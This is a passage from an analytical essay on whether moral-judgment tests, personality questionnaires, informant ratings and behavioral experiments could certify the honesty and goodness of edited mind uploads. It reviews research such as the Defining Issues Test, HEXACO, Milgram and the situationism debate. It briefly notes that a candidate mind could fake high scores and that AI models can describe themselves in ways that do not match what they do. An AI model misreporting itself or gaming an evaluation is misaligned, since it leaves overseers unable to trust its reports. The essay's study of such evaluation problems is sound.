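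Participants then watched the shocks and faced the choice again. About a third switched, mostly to spread the pain fairly, and Bostyn says the first decision did not predict the second. Both can be true if a large majority chose the same option each time. For example, if 79% choose it each time, regardless of their earlier choice, about a third will switch. So even watching someone make a real moral choice may not help much in predicting what they will do in the same room a few minutes later.

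The wording of a hypothetical question also affects the answers. Tassy, Oullier and colleagues (2013), in *Discrepancies between Judgment and Choice of Action in Moral Dilemmas*, gave 240 students a set of dilemmas and asked two questions about each: "Is it acceptable to…?" and "Would you…?" Students found it acceptable to sacrifice the few in 43% of cases but said they would do it in 51%. Some of them were therefore willing to do things they considered wrong. When the victim was a parent, child or sibling, 38% found the sacrifice acceptable but only 30% said they would make it.

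Both questions were hypothetical, so the study compares two kinds of statement and does not measure conduct. It suggests that a certifier should at least ask an upload both what it would do and what it approves of, and should vary who gets hurt. An upload might well answer differently about a stranger than about one of its own copies.

### People who judge well and behave no better

If good moral reasoning led to good conduct, ethics professors should behave unusually well. In 2014, Schwitzgebel and the philosopher Joshua Rust published a survey of 198 ethics professors, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors from other departments. They asked about eight matters, including voting, giving to charity, answering students' emails and keeping in touch with one's mother. They could check the answers on some of these against records or the professors' responses to emails.

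The ethicists held stricter views on some questions but did not behave clearly better on any. In the most striking example, 60% of the ethicists said that regularly eating the meat of mammals was morally bad, compared with 45% of the other philosophers and 19% of the remaining professors. Yet 37% of the ethicists had eaten some at their last evening meal, compared with 33% and 45% in the other two groups. When Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner repeated the survey with 417 professors in German-speaking countries in 2019, the ethicists reported eating less meat, but again they behaved no better on most other matters.

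These professors did not take a test of moral judgment, and almost all professors would probably do well on one, so the surveys provide little evidence about how people with low scores behave. The results do suggest that above a certain level, more skill in moral reasoning makes little difference to behavior. Ni and colleagues summarize the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's explanation, which is that emotion and intuition produce most moral judgments and reasoning mainly justifies them afterwards. If so, someone very good at reasoning would be very good at defending what they were already going to do.

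People with a record of bad conduct can also give normal answers. In 2010 Maaike Cima and colleagues gave moral dilemmas to 14 psychopathic offenders, a group of other offenders and a group of people with no criminal record. The three groups gave much the same answers, and all thought it worse to harm somebody directly than by impersonal means. But with so few psychopathic offenders, the study could have detected only a large difference. Other researchers have linked antisocial traits to a greater willingness to sacrifice people in such dilemmas. These tests may therefore identify some psychopathic people, but a certifier could not rely on them to do so.

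A change to the brain can ruin the way someone acts and still leave them with a very good score on a test of moral judgment. After surgery for a brain tumor damaged his frontal lobes, a patient known as EVR could no longer manage his working or personal life. Jeffrey Saver and Antonio Damasio reported in 1991 that he could still think of several ways to solve a social problem and foresee what each would lead to. He scored between stages 4 and 5 on Kohlberg's interview, higher than most adults. EVR is only one person, and his decisions were mostly foolish rather than cruel.

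### Answering as somebody else

The participants in these studies had little reason to cheat on the test itself, but a candidate for a certificate would have a reason to. Early results on the Defining Issues Test were reassuring. When Colin McGeorge asked students in 1975 to fake a good score, they scored no higher than when they answered honestly, although they could lower their scores on purpose.

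In 1983, Nicholas Emler and two colleagues got around this by having students take the test twice, once as themselves and once as they thought a person with particular political views would answer. Moderate and right-wing students raised their scores when they answered as a left-wing radical, so they must already have understood the high-scoring statements well enough to pick them out. Perhaps the students in 1975 had not known what the scorers were looking for, and the political role gave Emler's students a hint. Emler's group argued that the test measured political identity more than moral maturity.

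Defenders of the test can reply that students playing a role were not giving their own judgments, so their answers are not evidence of what the test measures when people are honest. That is a reasonable defense in research, where most people have no reason to pretend. A certifier can't assume the same of an upload, and because the scoring rules are published, an upload that had read them would not need a hint to fake a high score.

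Scores can also rise when no one is faking. *Does Moral Education Improve Moral Judgment?* (1985) reviewed 55 studies of courses meant to develop moral judgment, all using the Defining Issues Test, and found that some kinds of course raise scores modestly. Those students may have learned to reason better, but this does not show that they behaved better. A higher score after an edit would not show better behavior either.

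### The case for the defense

Researchers who use these tests have known about the gap between judgment and action for decades and have two explanations for it. One is that judgment is only part of what moral action requires. Rest proposed that a person must notice that a situation raises a moral question, judge what would be right, want to do it more than anything else, and have the self-control to carry it through. *Practical Implications of Empirically Studying Moral Decision-Making* (Heinzelmann, Ugazio and Tobler, 2012) points out that this theory predicts a positive but weak correlation between judgment and action, which is what Blasi found.

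Stephens (2018), in *Bridging the Divide*, tested a version of the theory on 380 American secondary students. He asked whether they thought various kinds of cheating were morally wrong, whether they felt personally obliged not to cheat, how readily they accepted excuses for it, and how often they did it. A model that included all four fitted the answers better than one in which judgment led directly to conduct. Readiness to accept excuses accounted for much of the link between judgment and conduct. Students who thought cheating was wrong were less ready to accept excuses, and students who accepted fewer excuses cheated less.

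This supports the theory only weakly, because the students reported their own cheating and answered everything in one survey, so some may have cheated first and found the excuses afterwards. Even if the theory is right, it does not help a certifier much, because the test measures only one of the four things moral action needs, and a good score leaves the other three unknown. A bad score may not be informative either, since people may be able to act well without good judgment. In the prisoner's dilemma experiment, the low scorers began by cooperating about as often as the high scorers.

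The other explanation is that a single act is a poor measure of conduct. Whether somebody cheats on a particular afternoon depends on their mood, the task and who is watching. In the standard theory, the observed correlation equals the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. Suppose the test has a reliability of 0.8 and a single act only 0.2. The square root of 0.16 is 0.4, so a true correlation of 0.5 would be observed as 0.2, and the judgment tests would be much better than they look. The switching in Bostyn's laboratory partly fits this argument, but many of those who switched did so on principle.

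If this were the whole explanation, the correlation should rise when researchers observe more than one act, but there is little sign that it does. The Mexican students made between five and nine decisions each, and their test scores still did not directly predict cooperation. *Do ethics matter?*, a meta-analysis of research on organizational citizenship (helpful conduct at work beyond one's duties), covers a whole pattern of behavior. It reports a correlation of 0.26 for moral reasoning, only a little higher than that found by Villegas de Posada and Vargas-Trujillo, who also found that differences in method did not affect the strength of the link. The tests may well be somewhat better than studies of single acts suggest, but nobody has shown that they are close to good enough to judge an individual.

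### What a high score could certify

A high score on Kohlberg's interview or the Defining Issues Test is fair evidence that a mind can tell principled reasons from selfish ones. If it answered honestly, it also prefers the principled ones, at least on test questions. An employer might want to know this about an upload whose job, such as being a judge, requires it to explain its decisions.

The tests could also serve as a quick check for damage. If an edited copy scored far below the saved original, its editors would have good reason to stop and investigate. An unchanged score would offer little reassurance, because EVR's score was excellent after his injury.

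A high score would not justify any of the three certificates in the previous section. The evidence is weakest on honesty, and no one in these experiments had a chance to seize power. Even the general link between scores and good conduct is too weak. At r = 0.2, about 64% of the top tenth of scorers would behave better than average, and about 5% would be among the worst-behaved tenth. Without a test, the figures would be 50% and 10%. Choosing from the top tenth of scorers would therefore halve the risk of getting one of the worst candidates, which is useful for a test that takes an hour but not enough to certify a mind that will be copied.

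Those odds also hold only if judgment and motivation are related in an edited upload as they are in ordinary people. An edit to make a mind more benevolent would presumably change what it wants, since most people already know they should be kind. So a test of judgment could give the same score whether or not the edit had worked.

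## Ratings by the person and by people who know them

The obvious way to find out what people want and usually do is to ask them, since they know what they were thinking and feeling when they acted. Researchers can also ask their friends and colleagues, who may have watched them for years.

### Three questionnaires

The HEXACO inventory is a questionnaire on six broad personality traits. One of them, honesty-humility, has four parts: sincerity, fairness (meaning avoiding fraud and corruption), modesty, and a lack of interest in luxury and status. People rate how much they agree with statements about themselves, including that they would steal a million dollars if they knew they could never get caught. A common short version has ten statements for each trait.

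Moral identity scales measure how much being a good person matters to someone's idea of who they are. In the best-known one, published by Karl Aquino and Americus Reed in 2002, respondents first imagine a person with nine traits. *Does a Good Company Reduce the Unhealthy Behavior of Its Members?*, a study of employees, lists them as caring, compassionate, fair, friendly, generous, helpful, hardworking, honest and kind. Respondents then rate statements about these traits. The "internalization" half of the scale has statements such as "It would make me feel good to be a person who has these characteristics." Few people would disagree with that, whatever their character. The "symbolization" half covers displaying the traits, and includes "I often wear clothes that identify me as having these characteristics."

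The Moral Character Questionnaire, which Michael Furr and colleagues published in 2022, is the most direct of the three. Six of its 30 statements are about being moral in general, and respondents decide for themselves what that means. The others cover honesty, compassion, fairness, loyalty, respect and purity, with statements such as "I am a compassionate person" and "I shift my loyalties easily." Ağbuğa and Ağbuğa gave a translation to 492 students (*Reliability and Validity Study of the Turkish Version of Moral Character Questionnaire*, 2026). They dropped five statements that fitted badly, and the remaining 25 had a high combined reliability of 0.93, but the study did not compare the answers with anything the students did.

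### How well self-ratings predict conduct

Honesty-humility has the best record. Heck, Thielmann and colleagues (2018), in *Who lies?*, reanalyzed 16 studies in which a total of 4,855 people filled in the questionnaire and had a chance to lie for money, usually €5. In a typical study, participants rolled a die in private and won if they reported a particular number. Nobody could tell whether a given person had lied, but the researchers knew how often the number should come up. If a share *d* of people will claim to have won whatever they roll, and the chance of really winning is *p*, the share who claim to have won is

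d + (1 − d) × p

For example, if the chance of winning is one in four and half the participants say they won, then a third of all participants were prepared to lie. Heck and colleagues estimated that 26% of participants across all the studies were prepared to lie. The estimate was about 38% for people one standard deviation below average in honesty-humility and about 15% for people one standard deviation above.

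This result has held up well. The link was no weaker in the half of the studies where at least two weeks passed between the questionnaire and the game, so people were probably not just trying to be consistent with their earlier answers. The statements about modesty and luxury predicted lying roughly as well as those about fraud. Hilbig, Thielmann and Heck (2024), in *Filling in the missing pieces*, still single out honesty-humility as one of the traits that robustly predict dishonesty.

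A certifier would care most about the very high scorers. Only about 2% of people score more than two standard deviations above the average. At that score, the estimated share willing to lie for a few euros is much lower than average, but it is still 8.5%.

The results for moral identity are weaker. Hertz and Krettenauer (2016), in *Does moral identity effectively predict moral behavior?*, combined 111 studies and found an average correlation of 0.22 with moral behavior. By the formula for reading a correlation, the person with the stronger moral identity behaves better in about 57 pairs out of 100. The link was stronger in studies that relied entirely on self-reports, probably in part because people who flatter themselves on one questionnaire also do so on the next. For behavior that researchers observed, the figure is 0.17, or 55 pairs out of 100, according to Crone and Levy (2018), in *Are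 Free Will Believers Nicer People?*

Crone and Levy got a similar result in four studies, with 921 Americans recruited online. Participants divided small sums between themselves and a charity, and in three of the studies they also reported a private die roll for a bonus. Internalization had a correlation of 0.17 with generosity and −0.16 with cheating. The link with cheating is probably stronger than that, because luck accounts for much of what people report in a dice game. Symbolization, the half of the scale about displaying one's virtues, predicted both more weakly (0.09 and −0.07). Hertz and Krettenauer conclude that moral identity predicts moral action no better than other psychological measures do, and its correlation is close to that of moral reasoning tests.

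Questions about what people value may predict even less. The revised Moral Foundations Questionnaire measures how strongly people endorse care, equality, reward according to merit, loyalty, authority and purity. In a 2024 test, 1,099 adults in Turkey filled it in and played two games, one about contributing money to a common pool and the other about giving money to another player. Total scores correlated with contributions at only 0.06, and care scores correlated with giving at 0.07. A rival questionnaire, which treats morality as a set of solutions to problems of cooperation, did better, with correlations of 0.22 for contributing and 0.15 for giving. However, the researchers paid out the games for only two participants, chosen by lottery, so participants may not have taken their choices very seriously.

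### What friends and colleagues can see

A self-rating comes from one person, who has a strong interest in the result. In *Agreement on the perception of moral character*, Helzer, Furr and colleagues tested whether other people would agree with people's self-ratings. They had 173 students and local residents rate themselves on statements from an early version of the Moral Character Questionnaire, such as "Tells the truth" and "Treats everyone in a similar way." They also had 493 friends, relatives and acquaintances of these participants rate them on the same statements. Self-ratings agreed with the informants' ratings, and the informants agreed with one another, both about how moral a person was overall and about that person's particular strengths and weaknesses.

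Helzer and colleagues argue that this agreement is evidence that moral character exists. A sister and a coworker see somebody in different places, so if they reach the same opinion, something in the person is probably responsible. But two people who are fond of somebody may both rate that person highly on everything, so the researchers asked the informants how much they liked the person, to see how far liking affected the agreement.

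In *Agreement and Similarity in Self-Other Perceptions of Moral Character*, pairs of people who knew each other well rated their own and each other's character. They tended to assume that the other person's character was like their own, but their ratings of the same person agreed moderately well even after the researchers allowed for this. Low scores for honesty-humility and guilt proneness correlated with delinquency and misconduct at work, both when people rated themselves and when the other person rated them.

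Honesty is one of the harder virtues for an outsider to judge. Sun and Schwitzgebel point out that an observer can catch a liar only by knowing the truth and noticing that the person is misrepresenting it, while a lack of compassion is harder to hide. So a skilled liar may have many friends who sincerely describe him as honest.

Affection also biases informants' ratings. According to the research Sun and Schwitzgebel review, people who know someone well judge them more accurately, but people who like someone judge them less accurately and too favorably. The best informant would know the person well without being especially fond of them. Such informants are rare, because those who know us best usually like us, and people asked to name informants tend to choose admirers. On average, informants rate people even more favorably than those people rate themselves.

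Informants' generosity may do less harm than it seems to. Luan et al. (2019) note that informants tend to rate everyone generously, while some people overrate themselves and others underrate themselves. If all the ratings are too high by a similar amount, the ranking changes little. A certifier with a fixed pass mark would still pass too many candidates, unless the mark was based on informants' ratings of other people.

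Some evidence also favors informants who are fond of the person. In *Who knows best what the next year will hold for you?*, 189 people and 1,352 informants made predictions about the people's coming year, such as how many new friends they would make. Informants who knew and liked the person less made less accurate predictions. But the people themselves and informants they had nominated reported the outcomes, so a shared rosy view could have made the friends' predictions look more accurate than they were.

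### Averaging several informants

Some of an informant's errors are personal, and averaging reduces them. If the ratings of any two informants have a correlation of *r*, the average of *k* informants has a reliability of

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

If *r* is 0.3, one informant's rating has a reliability of 0.3, the average of five informants' ratings has 0.68, and the average of ten has 0.81. These figures hold only if the informants make their mistakes independently. Friends who have all heard the same stories share some of their mistakes, and ratings from a thousand copies of one uploaded colleague would add little to that colleague's own rating. Sun and Schwitzgebel suggest drawing informants from different parts of a person's life, such as a friend, a romantic partner and a coworker.

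Averaging informants' ratings also cannot remove goodwill that they all share. Pringle, Sun and Carlson (2024), in *What is the moral person like?*, tried to separate this goodwill from real insight. They studied one sample of 266 students and another of 192 people who each brought along someone who knew them well. After adjusting for raters' tendencies to rate people favorably and to agree with any statement, they divided the ratings into what the person and the informants agreed on, what only the person saw, and what only the informants saw.

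According to *Moral character is shaped by self-view, reputation, and shared perceptions* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2024), a news report on the study, the shared view accounted for less than a fifth of the impressions and the person's own view for about a quarter. The informants' separate view added much less, and positivity had a large influence. In the second sample, people who scored high on the shared view also gave more money to a common fund in a laboratory game.

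This evidence comes from one game with fewer than 200 players, but it suggests that a certifier should pay most attention to what a candidate and the informants agree on. However, the method separates this shared view from goodwill by comparing many people, so a certifier with one candidate, whose self-rating and friends' ratings are all high, could not easily tell whether the shared view or goodwill explains them.

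### What happens when the score matters

Sun and Schwitzgebel cite a 2017 study by Jeromy Anglim and colleagues that compared job applicants' answers on the HEXACO with those of people who filled it in for research. The applicants scored higher on sincerity by *d* = 0.50 and on fairness by *d* = 0.86, where *d* is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average applicant scored higher on fairness than about 81% of the research volunteers.

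Suppose a certifier sets a pass mark for fairness that only a tenth of volunteers reach. If applicants score 0.86 standard deviations higher than volunteers, about a third of them would reach it. Some applicants may have been fairer than the volunteers, but this is unlikely to explain the whole difference. If everyone exaggerated equally, the certifier could simply raise the mark. But honest candidates presumably exaggerate least, so a higher mark might exclude them first. Employers also use integrity tests designed for hiring, which have their own body of research.

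Informants also have reasons not to be candid. Sun and Schwitzgebel note that informants may worry the person will find out what they said, or feel mean for saying it, and that people with a low opinion of somebody may decline to take part. A colleague of an upload that may soon run a police force would have more reason than most to withhold criticism.

Some people present themselves as moral even when no job depends on it. *Being good to look good* found that people who reported a strong moral character tended to make stricter moral judgments and were more likely to behave well. But they could also adapt their standards to suit their reputation, and be harder on others than on themselves. Xu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *The antecedents of moral identity*, cite a finding that narcissistic people report a stronger moral identity than others do, and suggest that narcissistic people display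 morality to win admiration.

### When better people give themselves lower marks

Sun and Schwitzgebel think that exaggeration may sometimes reverse the ranking, so that the better of two people reports being the worse one. This "rating inversion", as they call it, would matter more than a blurred ranking. Their main evidence is a 2014 study by Constantine Sedikides and colleagues, in which prisoners rated themselves as more moral, kinder, more honest and more trustworthy than the average member of the community, though not more law-abiding.

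The prisoners' answers show that people with a criminal conviction can rate themselves very highly for honesty. This does not prove that inversions happen, because most people outside prison also think they are better than average.

We can expect some good people to rate themselves lower than worse people do. Admitting one's faults may take some goodness, and seeing them may take some moral knowledge. Sun and Schwitzgebel give the example of a person who knows little about sexism and believes he is free of it, while someone who understands it better, and is less sexist as a result, still notices traces of it in himself. Good people may also hold themselves to standards they cannot meet, while others aim only for mediocrity and so meet their own standards. And humble people are unlikely to rate themselves as exceptionally humble.

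Informants' ratings could go wrong in the same way. A good person may tell friends about failings that a worse person would hide, and people with low standards may have friends who share them, as Eichmann did.

People with high honesty-humility scores lie less often in the dice games, so inversions cannot be the rule, at least for that trait. Concrete statements about stealing and bribery probably leave less room for modesty or ignorance than the question "How moral are you?" But inversions could still be common at the top of the scale, where a certifier would be looking. Heck and colleagues' statistical model assumes that the odds of lying change steadily with the score, so it could not have shown a reversal confined to the highest scorers.

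### Rating an edited upload

An edited upload would have decades of memories of being a slightly different person. Suppose it has to rate the statement "I often do things that help other people." If it answers from memory, it describes the person before the edit, and its score will stay the same however well the edit worked. If it answers from how it feels now, its score may rise before it has helped anyone.

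An edit could also change only the upload's self-image. Editors might strengthen the satisfaction the mind gets from thinking of itself as kind. It would then agree more strongly with most of the statements on a moral identity scale but treat people as it did before. In ordinary people, self-image and conduct have developed together over a lifetime, which may be part of why they correlate. Nobody knows whether they would still correlate after an edit to one of them. AI models can also describe themselves in ways that don't match what they do.

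A successful edit might lower the score even if the mind's standards did not change. If the unedited copy exaggerates its fairness as much as job applicants seem to, and the edited copy has become too honest to do so, the edited copy could score 0.86 standard deviations lower without being any less fair. Testers could promise both copies that nothing depends on their answers, but a mind being considered for high office would have little reason to believe them.

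Friends and colleagues could help to choose the person to upload. But once the upload has been edited, they can only describe the mind they knew before the edit. They could get to know the edited mind, but what they have heard about the edit might bias their judgment. People attribute good acts to a person's "true self" more readily than bad ones. So friends who hear that an edit has made someone kinder may believe that it brought out who she really was.

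People who know the person might be better at noticing damage. Among relatives of people with conditions such as Alzheimer's disease, those who see a change in the patient's moral character are the most likely to say the patient has become a different person. If an old friend insisted that the edited upload was "not her", the editors would have a reason to stop and investigate.

Testers could improve on this by not telling friends which copy has been edited. An old friend could spend a month with each copy and then rate both. The friend's affection should affect the two ratings about equally, so a difference between them would be some evidence of the edit's effect. Several friends could do the same with fresh pairs of copies. They would probably notice if one copy had become more patient or more generous with its time. They would be much less likely to notice that it had stopped telling lies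 they had never caught, and they would have no chance in a month of friendship to see how either copy treats people in its power.

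## Experiments on conduct and the dispute over stable traits

Friends can describe a person only in the situations they have shared, but an experimenter can give many people the same temptation or the same chance to help and record what each does. Psychologists have run such experiments for about a century, and the results led some philosophers to deny that most people have broad character traits. If edited uploads lack such traits, "is honest" would be the wrong sort of claim to certify.

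### Four classic experiments

In the 1920s, Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of American schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie and steal. In some tests, they secretly copied pupils' answers, then let the pupils mark their own papers. In others, they left coins where a child could take them. Time's *Cheater Children*, an early news report, describes May's tests on 245 pupils at a school in Manhattan. Even when teachers watched closely, 3% of the pupils cheated, and when the teachers left the room, pupils passed notes.

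Hartshorne and May wanted to know whether a child who was honest in one test would be honest in the next. Scores on different honesty tests had an average correlation of about 0.26, according to Vranas's *Against Moral Character Evaluations* (2009). So if one child was more honest than another on one test, that child was also more honest on a second test in about 58 pairs out of 100. Hartshorne and May concluded that honesty was "a function of the situation" and not an inner entity, according to *Character and Consistency*, a chapter of the philosopher John Doris's 2002 book.

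Few researchers since then have been able to afford a study that large, but smaller studies of other traits found even less consistency. A 1936 study measured 307 college students' punctuality for classes, appointments, breakfast, church and so on, and found an average correlation of 0.19. Another researcher observed 63 students for ten weeks and found average correlations of 0.08 for conscientious behavior and 0.05 for friendly behavior.

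In the early 1960s, Stanley Milgram recruited volunteers through a newspaper advertisement and told them to give a man in another room an electric shock whenever he made a mistake in a memory test. The shocks rose in 30 steps to 450 volts. The man was an actor and felt nothing, but the volunteers heard him scream and demand to be let out. An experimenter urged anyone who hesitated to go on, with phrases such as "Please continue." In the version philosophers discuss most, 65% of volunteers continued to 450 volts, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* (2016). In another version, two experimenters gave contradictory orders at 150 volts, and the volunteers stopped there or one step later.

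Milgram also asked people who had not taken part what they would do. Doris (1998), in *Persons, Situations, and Virtue Ethics*, reports that on average they expected to stop at about 150 volts and thought at most 1 or 2% of others would reach 450. For ethical reasons, researchers now rarely repeat the full procedure. In 2009 Jerry Burger published a version that ended at 150 volts. He found that 70% of his volunteers were ready to continue past that point, compared with 82.5% of Milgram's. This suggests that people have not changed much, but it can't show how many of Burger's volunteers would have gone to 450.

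John Darley and Daniel Batson asked students at Princeton Theological Seminary to walk to another building and give a talk. One of the topics was the parable of the Good Samaritan, who stops to help an injured stranger. On the way, each student passed someone working with the experimenters who pretended to be in distress. Upton (2009) reports in *Virtue Ethics and Moral Psychology* that 63% of the students with plenty of time offered help, compared with 45% of those who were just on time and 10% of those in a hurry. Only 40 students took part, so that 10% is one or two people, and the exact percentages are not very reliable.

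In an experiment reported in 1972, Alice Isen and Paula Levin left a dime in the coin return of some public telephones in shopping plazas and not in others. As each caller left the booth, a woman dropped a folder of papers in the way. Of the 16 callers who had found a dime, 14 helped her pick up the papers, but only one of the other 25 did. This is the least secure of the four experiments. Two teams repeated it in the 1970s and found no effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia acknowledges problems with replication, but adds that many other studies of mood and helping found a similar pattern.

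The three experiments on adults observed each person only once. They show that circumstances can change what most people do, but not whether any particular person is inconsistent. The percentages would be the same even if the 35% who stopped before 450 volts were also the people who would help a stranger when late. To find out, researchers have to follow the same people through several situations, as Hartshorne and May did.

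### The argument against broad traits

Doris and another philosopher, Gilbert Harman, used these findings to attack a very old idea. Aristotle thought that a good character was firm and hard to change, and most people expect an honest person to be honest with friends, strangers and tax inspectors alike. Put simply, the argument goes like this:

1. A person with a broad trait, such as honesty or compassion, acts on it reliably in many different kinds of situation, including difficult ones.
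2. If most people had such traits, careful observation would find most people behaving consistently from one kind of situation to another.
3. Careful observation finds low correlations between situations. It also finds that small things, such as being a few minutes late, have a large effect on whether people do what a compassionate person would do.
4. Therefore, most people do not have broad virtues or vices.

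Doris adds that people do have "local" traits, which are stable but very narrow. Someone might be reliably helpful after finding a dime and reliably unhelpful otherwise. The same person can have both good and bad local traits. Doris therefore advises people to worry less about building character and more about which situations they enter. A married man whose attractive colleague invites him to dinner while his wife is away should decline, however sincerely he values fidelity, because he can't be sure what he will do after drinking wine with her.

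The conclusion applies to most people, not everyone. A review of Doris's *Lack of Character* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* points out that he considers broad traits much rarer than we think, not nonexistent. Harman went further and suggested that there may be no such thing as character. He attributed belief in it to the "fundamental attribution error", the habit of explaining conduct by character and overlooking circumstances. Clarke, in *The fundamental attribution error and Harman's case against character traits*, replies that there are good reasons to doubt that this error is as common in everyday life as in the laboratory.

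Low correlations between acts also don't prove that situations explain everything else. David Funder and Daniel Ozer calculated in 1983 that the effect of the experimenter's distance on obedience in Milgram's experiments was equivalent to a correlation of 0.36, about the size that personality research often finds. Vranas answers that correlations were much lower in studies that observed the same people in several situations, which is true of all such studies described here.

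Many followers of Aristotle accept that most people lack the virtues and say that he thought so too. This may save the theory, but it doesn't help a certifier, who still has to recognize the few who have them. Vranas doubts that anyone can. He calls people "fragmented" if they would behave terribly in many situations and admirably in many others, and he argues that most people are like this. As evidence of terrible behavior he cites Milgram's experiments, and as evidence of admirable behavior he cites an experiment in which most participants risked electrocution to help a stranger. A majority in each experiment does not guarantee that most people would behave both ways. But if Vranas is right, a certifier can learn very little from a few good acts about whether somebody is fragmented, because fragmented people do good things too.

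### Averaging many acts

Like the defenders of moral-judgment tests, the psychologist Seymour Epstein objected to relying on single acts. He thought that averaging many of a person's acts, which psychologists call aggregation, would cancel out much of the chance variation in conduct, just as intelligence tests use many questions rather than one. He showed that, for several kinds of behavior, averages over more occasions were more reliable.

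The Spearman-Brown formula, given earlier for averaging informants, also works for *k* acts by one person if any two of them have a correlation of *r*. With *r* = 0.2, an average of 10 acts has a reliability of 0.71, and an average of 50 has a reliability of 0.93, which is as reliable as many respected psychological tests.

However, this figure describes how well one long record would agree with another long record. Predicting a single new act is much harder. Suppose we measure every act on a scale with a variance of 1. The average of *k* past acts then has a variance of (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)/*k*, and its covariance with a new act is *r*. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives the correlation between the record and the new act:

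*r*√*k* / √(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

As *k* grows, this gets closer to √*r* but never exceeds it. For *r* = 0.2, the ceiling is about 0.45:

| Acts observed | Reliability of the average | Correlation with one new act | Chance that the person with the better record acts better next time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 56% |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.38 | 62% |
| 50 | 0.93 | 0.43 | 64% |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 0.45 | 65% |

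Going from one act to ten helps a good deal, but going beyond ten adds only about three percentage points. Averaging removes the effects of chance and circumstance from the record of past acts, but they will still affect the new act. Even a tester who knew somebody's average honesty perfectly could account for only a fifth of the variation in a single honest or dishonest act.

For many purposes, that is not a serious problem. W. W. Norton's *The Person-Situation Debate*, a textbook chapter, notes that when we call somebody friendly or conscientious, we usually mean how they act over the long run. A good prediction of the average is therefore enough for a personality researcher. It is also enough for someone certifying that an upload is more honest than before its edit, since that is a claim about many acts. But a certificate that an upload won't seize power may depend on a single decision,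 and the ceiling applies in that case.

The table is also too optimistic because it assumes that every pair of situations has the same correlation, when conduct usually correlates more strongly across similar situations than across different ones. Vranas imagines testing honesty at school and at parties. Suppose two school acts have a correlation of 0.3, as do two party acts, while a school act and a party act have a correlation of only 0.1. Then even an unlimited record of conduct at school would correlate at most 0.1/0.3, or about 0.33, with average conduct at parties. For a single act at a party, the limit is 0.1/√0.3, or about 0.18, which is lower than the table's figure for watching just one act. Testers face much the same problem when they watch an upload resist small temptations and want to predict what it would do with great power, which is hard to stage.

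Vranas also has data on averages. Hartshorne and his colleagues combined 23 tests of honesty into one score, and combined smaller sets of tests for cooperation, self-restraint and persistence. The correlations between these combined scores ranged from 0.05 to 0.36. This is weak evidence against Epstein because the scores measure different virtues, and an honest child may not be persistent. It is better evidence against the idea that someone with one virtue probably has the others, which a certificate of general goodness would rely on.

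A more serious difficulty is that a correlation only ranks people, and Vranas observes that someone who is better than most people may still not be good. Suppose a person's average over ten earlier acts correlates at 0.38 with willingness to defy the experimenter in Milgram's study, and that this willingness follows a bell curve. Among the top tenth of scorers, nearly 40% would still go to 450 volts. That is a real improvement on the 65% of all participants who did so, but it is too high to call the group safe.

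### Traits as patterns

William Fleeson suggested treating a trait as a whole distribution of behavior, with a center and a spread, rather than as a single number. To measure that distribution, he asked people several times a day how they had been behaving. *How Stable, Really?* summarizes work by Fleeson and Gallagher in which people varied more from moment to moment than they differed from one another. The typical person regularly showed most levels of most traits. Yet a person's score on an ordinary questionnaire generally predicted the center of their distribution.

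This helps explain how character can be real even though single acts are unpredictable. A more recent study, *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations*, found that differences between people made up 48% of the variation in momentary extraversion and 58% in momentary agreeableness. The rest was variation within each person. A share of 58% means that a person's agreeableness at two randomly chosen moments correlates at about 0.58, far above the 0.2 in the table. The corresponding ceiling would be about 0.76.

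These figures probably make conduct look more consistent than it is. The participants described their own behavior, so someone with a flattering self-image would consistently report being agreeable. They also had the same families and jobs from one day to the next, which would make anybody look steadier than a series of unfamiliar tests would. The figures also cover friendliness and tact, which are different from moral conduct such as refusing a bribe.

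Fleeson's idea is still useful to a certifier because it draws attention to how much a person's behavior varies. If two uploads were equally honest on average, the one whose honesty varied less would be safer. But a certifier cares most about the worst acts, and a sample of ordinary moments contains very few of them.

Walter Mischel looked for patterns in how a person's behavior varies across situations. His 1968 book *Personality and Assessment* helped start the dispute, but he later complained that people had misread it as a claim that individual differences don't matter. He and his colleagues watched children at a summer camp and recorded how aggressive each child was in situations such as being teased by another child or warned by an adult. One child might rarely become aggressive when teased, while another often did. The researchers described each child by a set of "if… then…" patterns,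 which they called a behavioral signature.

Mischel and Yuichi Shoda explained these patterns with the cognitive-affective personality system, or CAPS. In this model, the features of a situation that a person notices activate their beliefs, goals and feelings, which then lead to an act. Someone who can't take criticism may react to it the same way at a bowling alley and in the office, though an observer would call these very different situations. The study of momentary behavior offers some support for this, since about a quarter of the variation in how much deception people saw around them came from lasting differences between people.

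CAPS could therefore explain why conduct looks inconsistent from outside even when the mind behind it is stable. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, Harman and Doris could accept most of the model. The model does not show that the patterns are broad or good. The psychologist John Johnson complained that it merely renames beliefs, desires and abilities. For a certifier, the main limitation is that an "if… then…" pattern covers only situations somebody has observed, so knowing how a child reacts to teasing doesn't tell us what the child would do as head of the camp.

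### Mixed traits

The philosopher Christian Miller agrees with Harman and Doris that most people are neither virtuous nor vicious, but thinks they still have broad traits. He calls these traits "mixed" because they are made up of good and bad dispositions. Someone may help out of sympathy, to relieve guilt, or to stay in a good mood, and fail to help for fear of embarrassment, so their behavior looks inconsistent even though their dispositions are stable. Miller bases this on a survey of dozens of studies of helping, in which most people did not give even moderately demanding help and often had unimpressive motives when they did help.

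Westra's *In Defense of Ordinary Moral Character Judgment* notes that many of these studies were small and might not replicate, although the survey is broad enough to survive some failures. His main objection is that if most people had mixed traits, as Miller's theory holds, their acquaintances should disagree about whether they are kind or cruel. Similarly, doctors who knew only two old viruses would keep giving contradictory diagnoses to a patient with a new virus that shared symptoms with both. But informants agree moderately well. In one meta-analysis, their ratings correlated at 0.40 for agreeableness and 0.44 for conscientiousness.

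This doesn't settle the matter, since friends who see somebody in the same settings could agree because they all see the same part of a mixed trait. Westra himself thinks that people judge character mainly by how somebody treats a limited social circle, while Miller's evidence comes largely from experiments with strangers. If so, both could be right. But an upload running a police force would deal mostly with strangers, so the conduct Miller studied matters more for its certificate than how it treats its friends.

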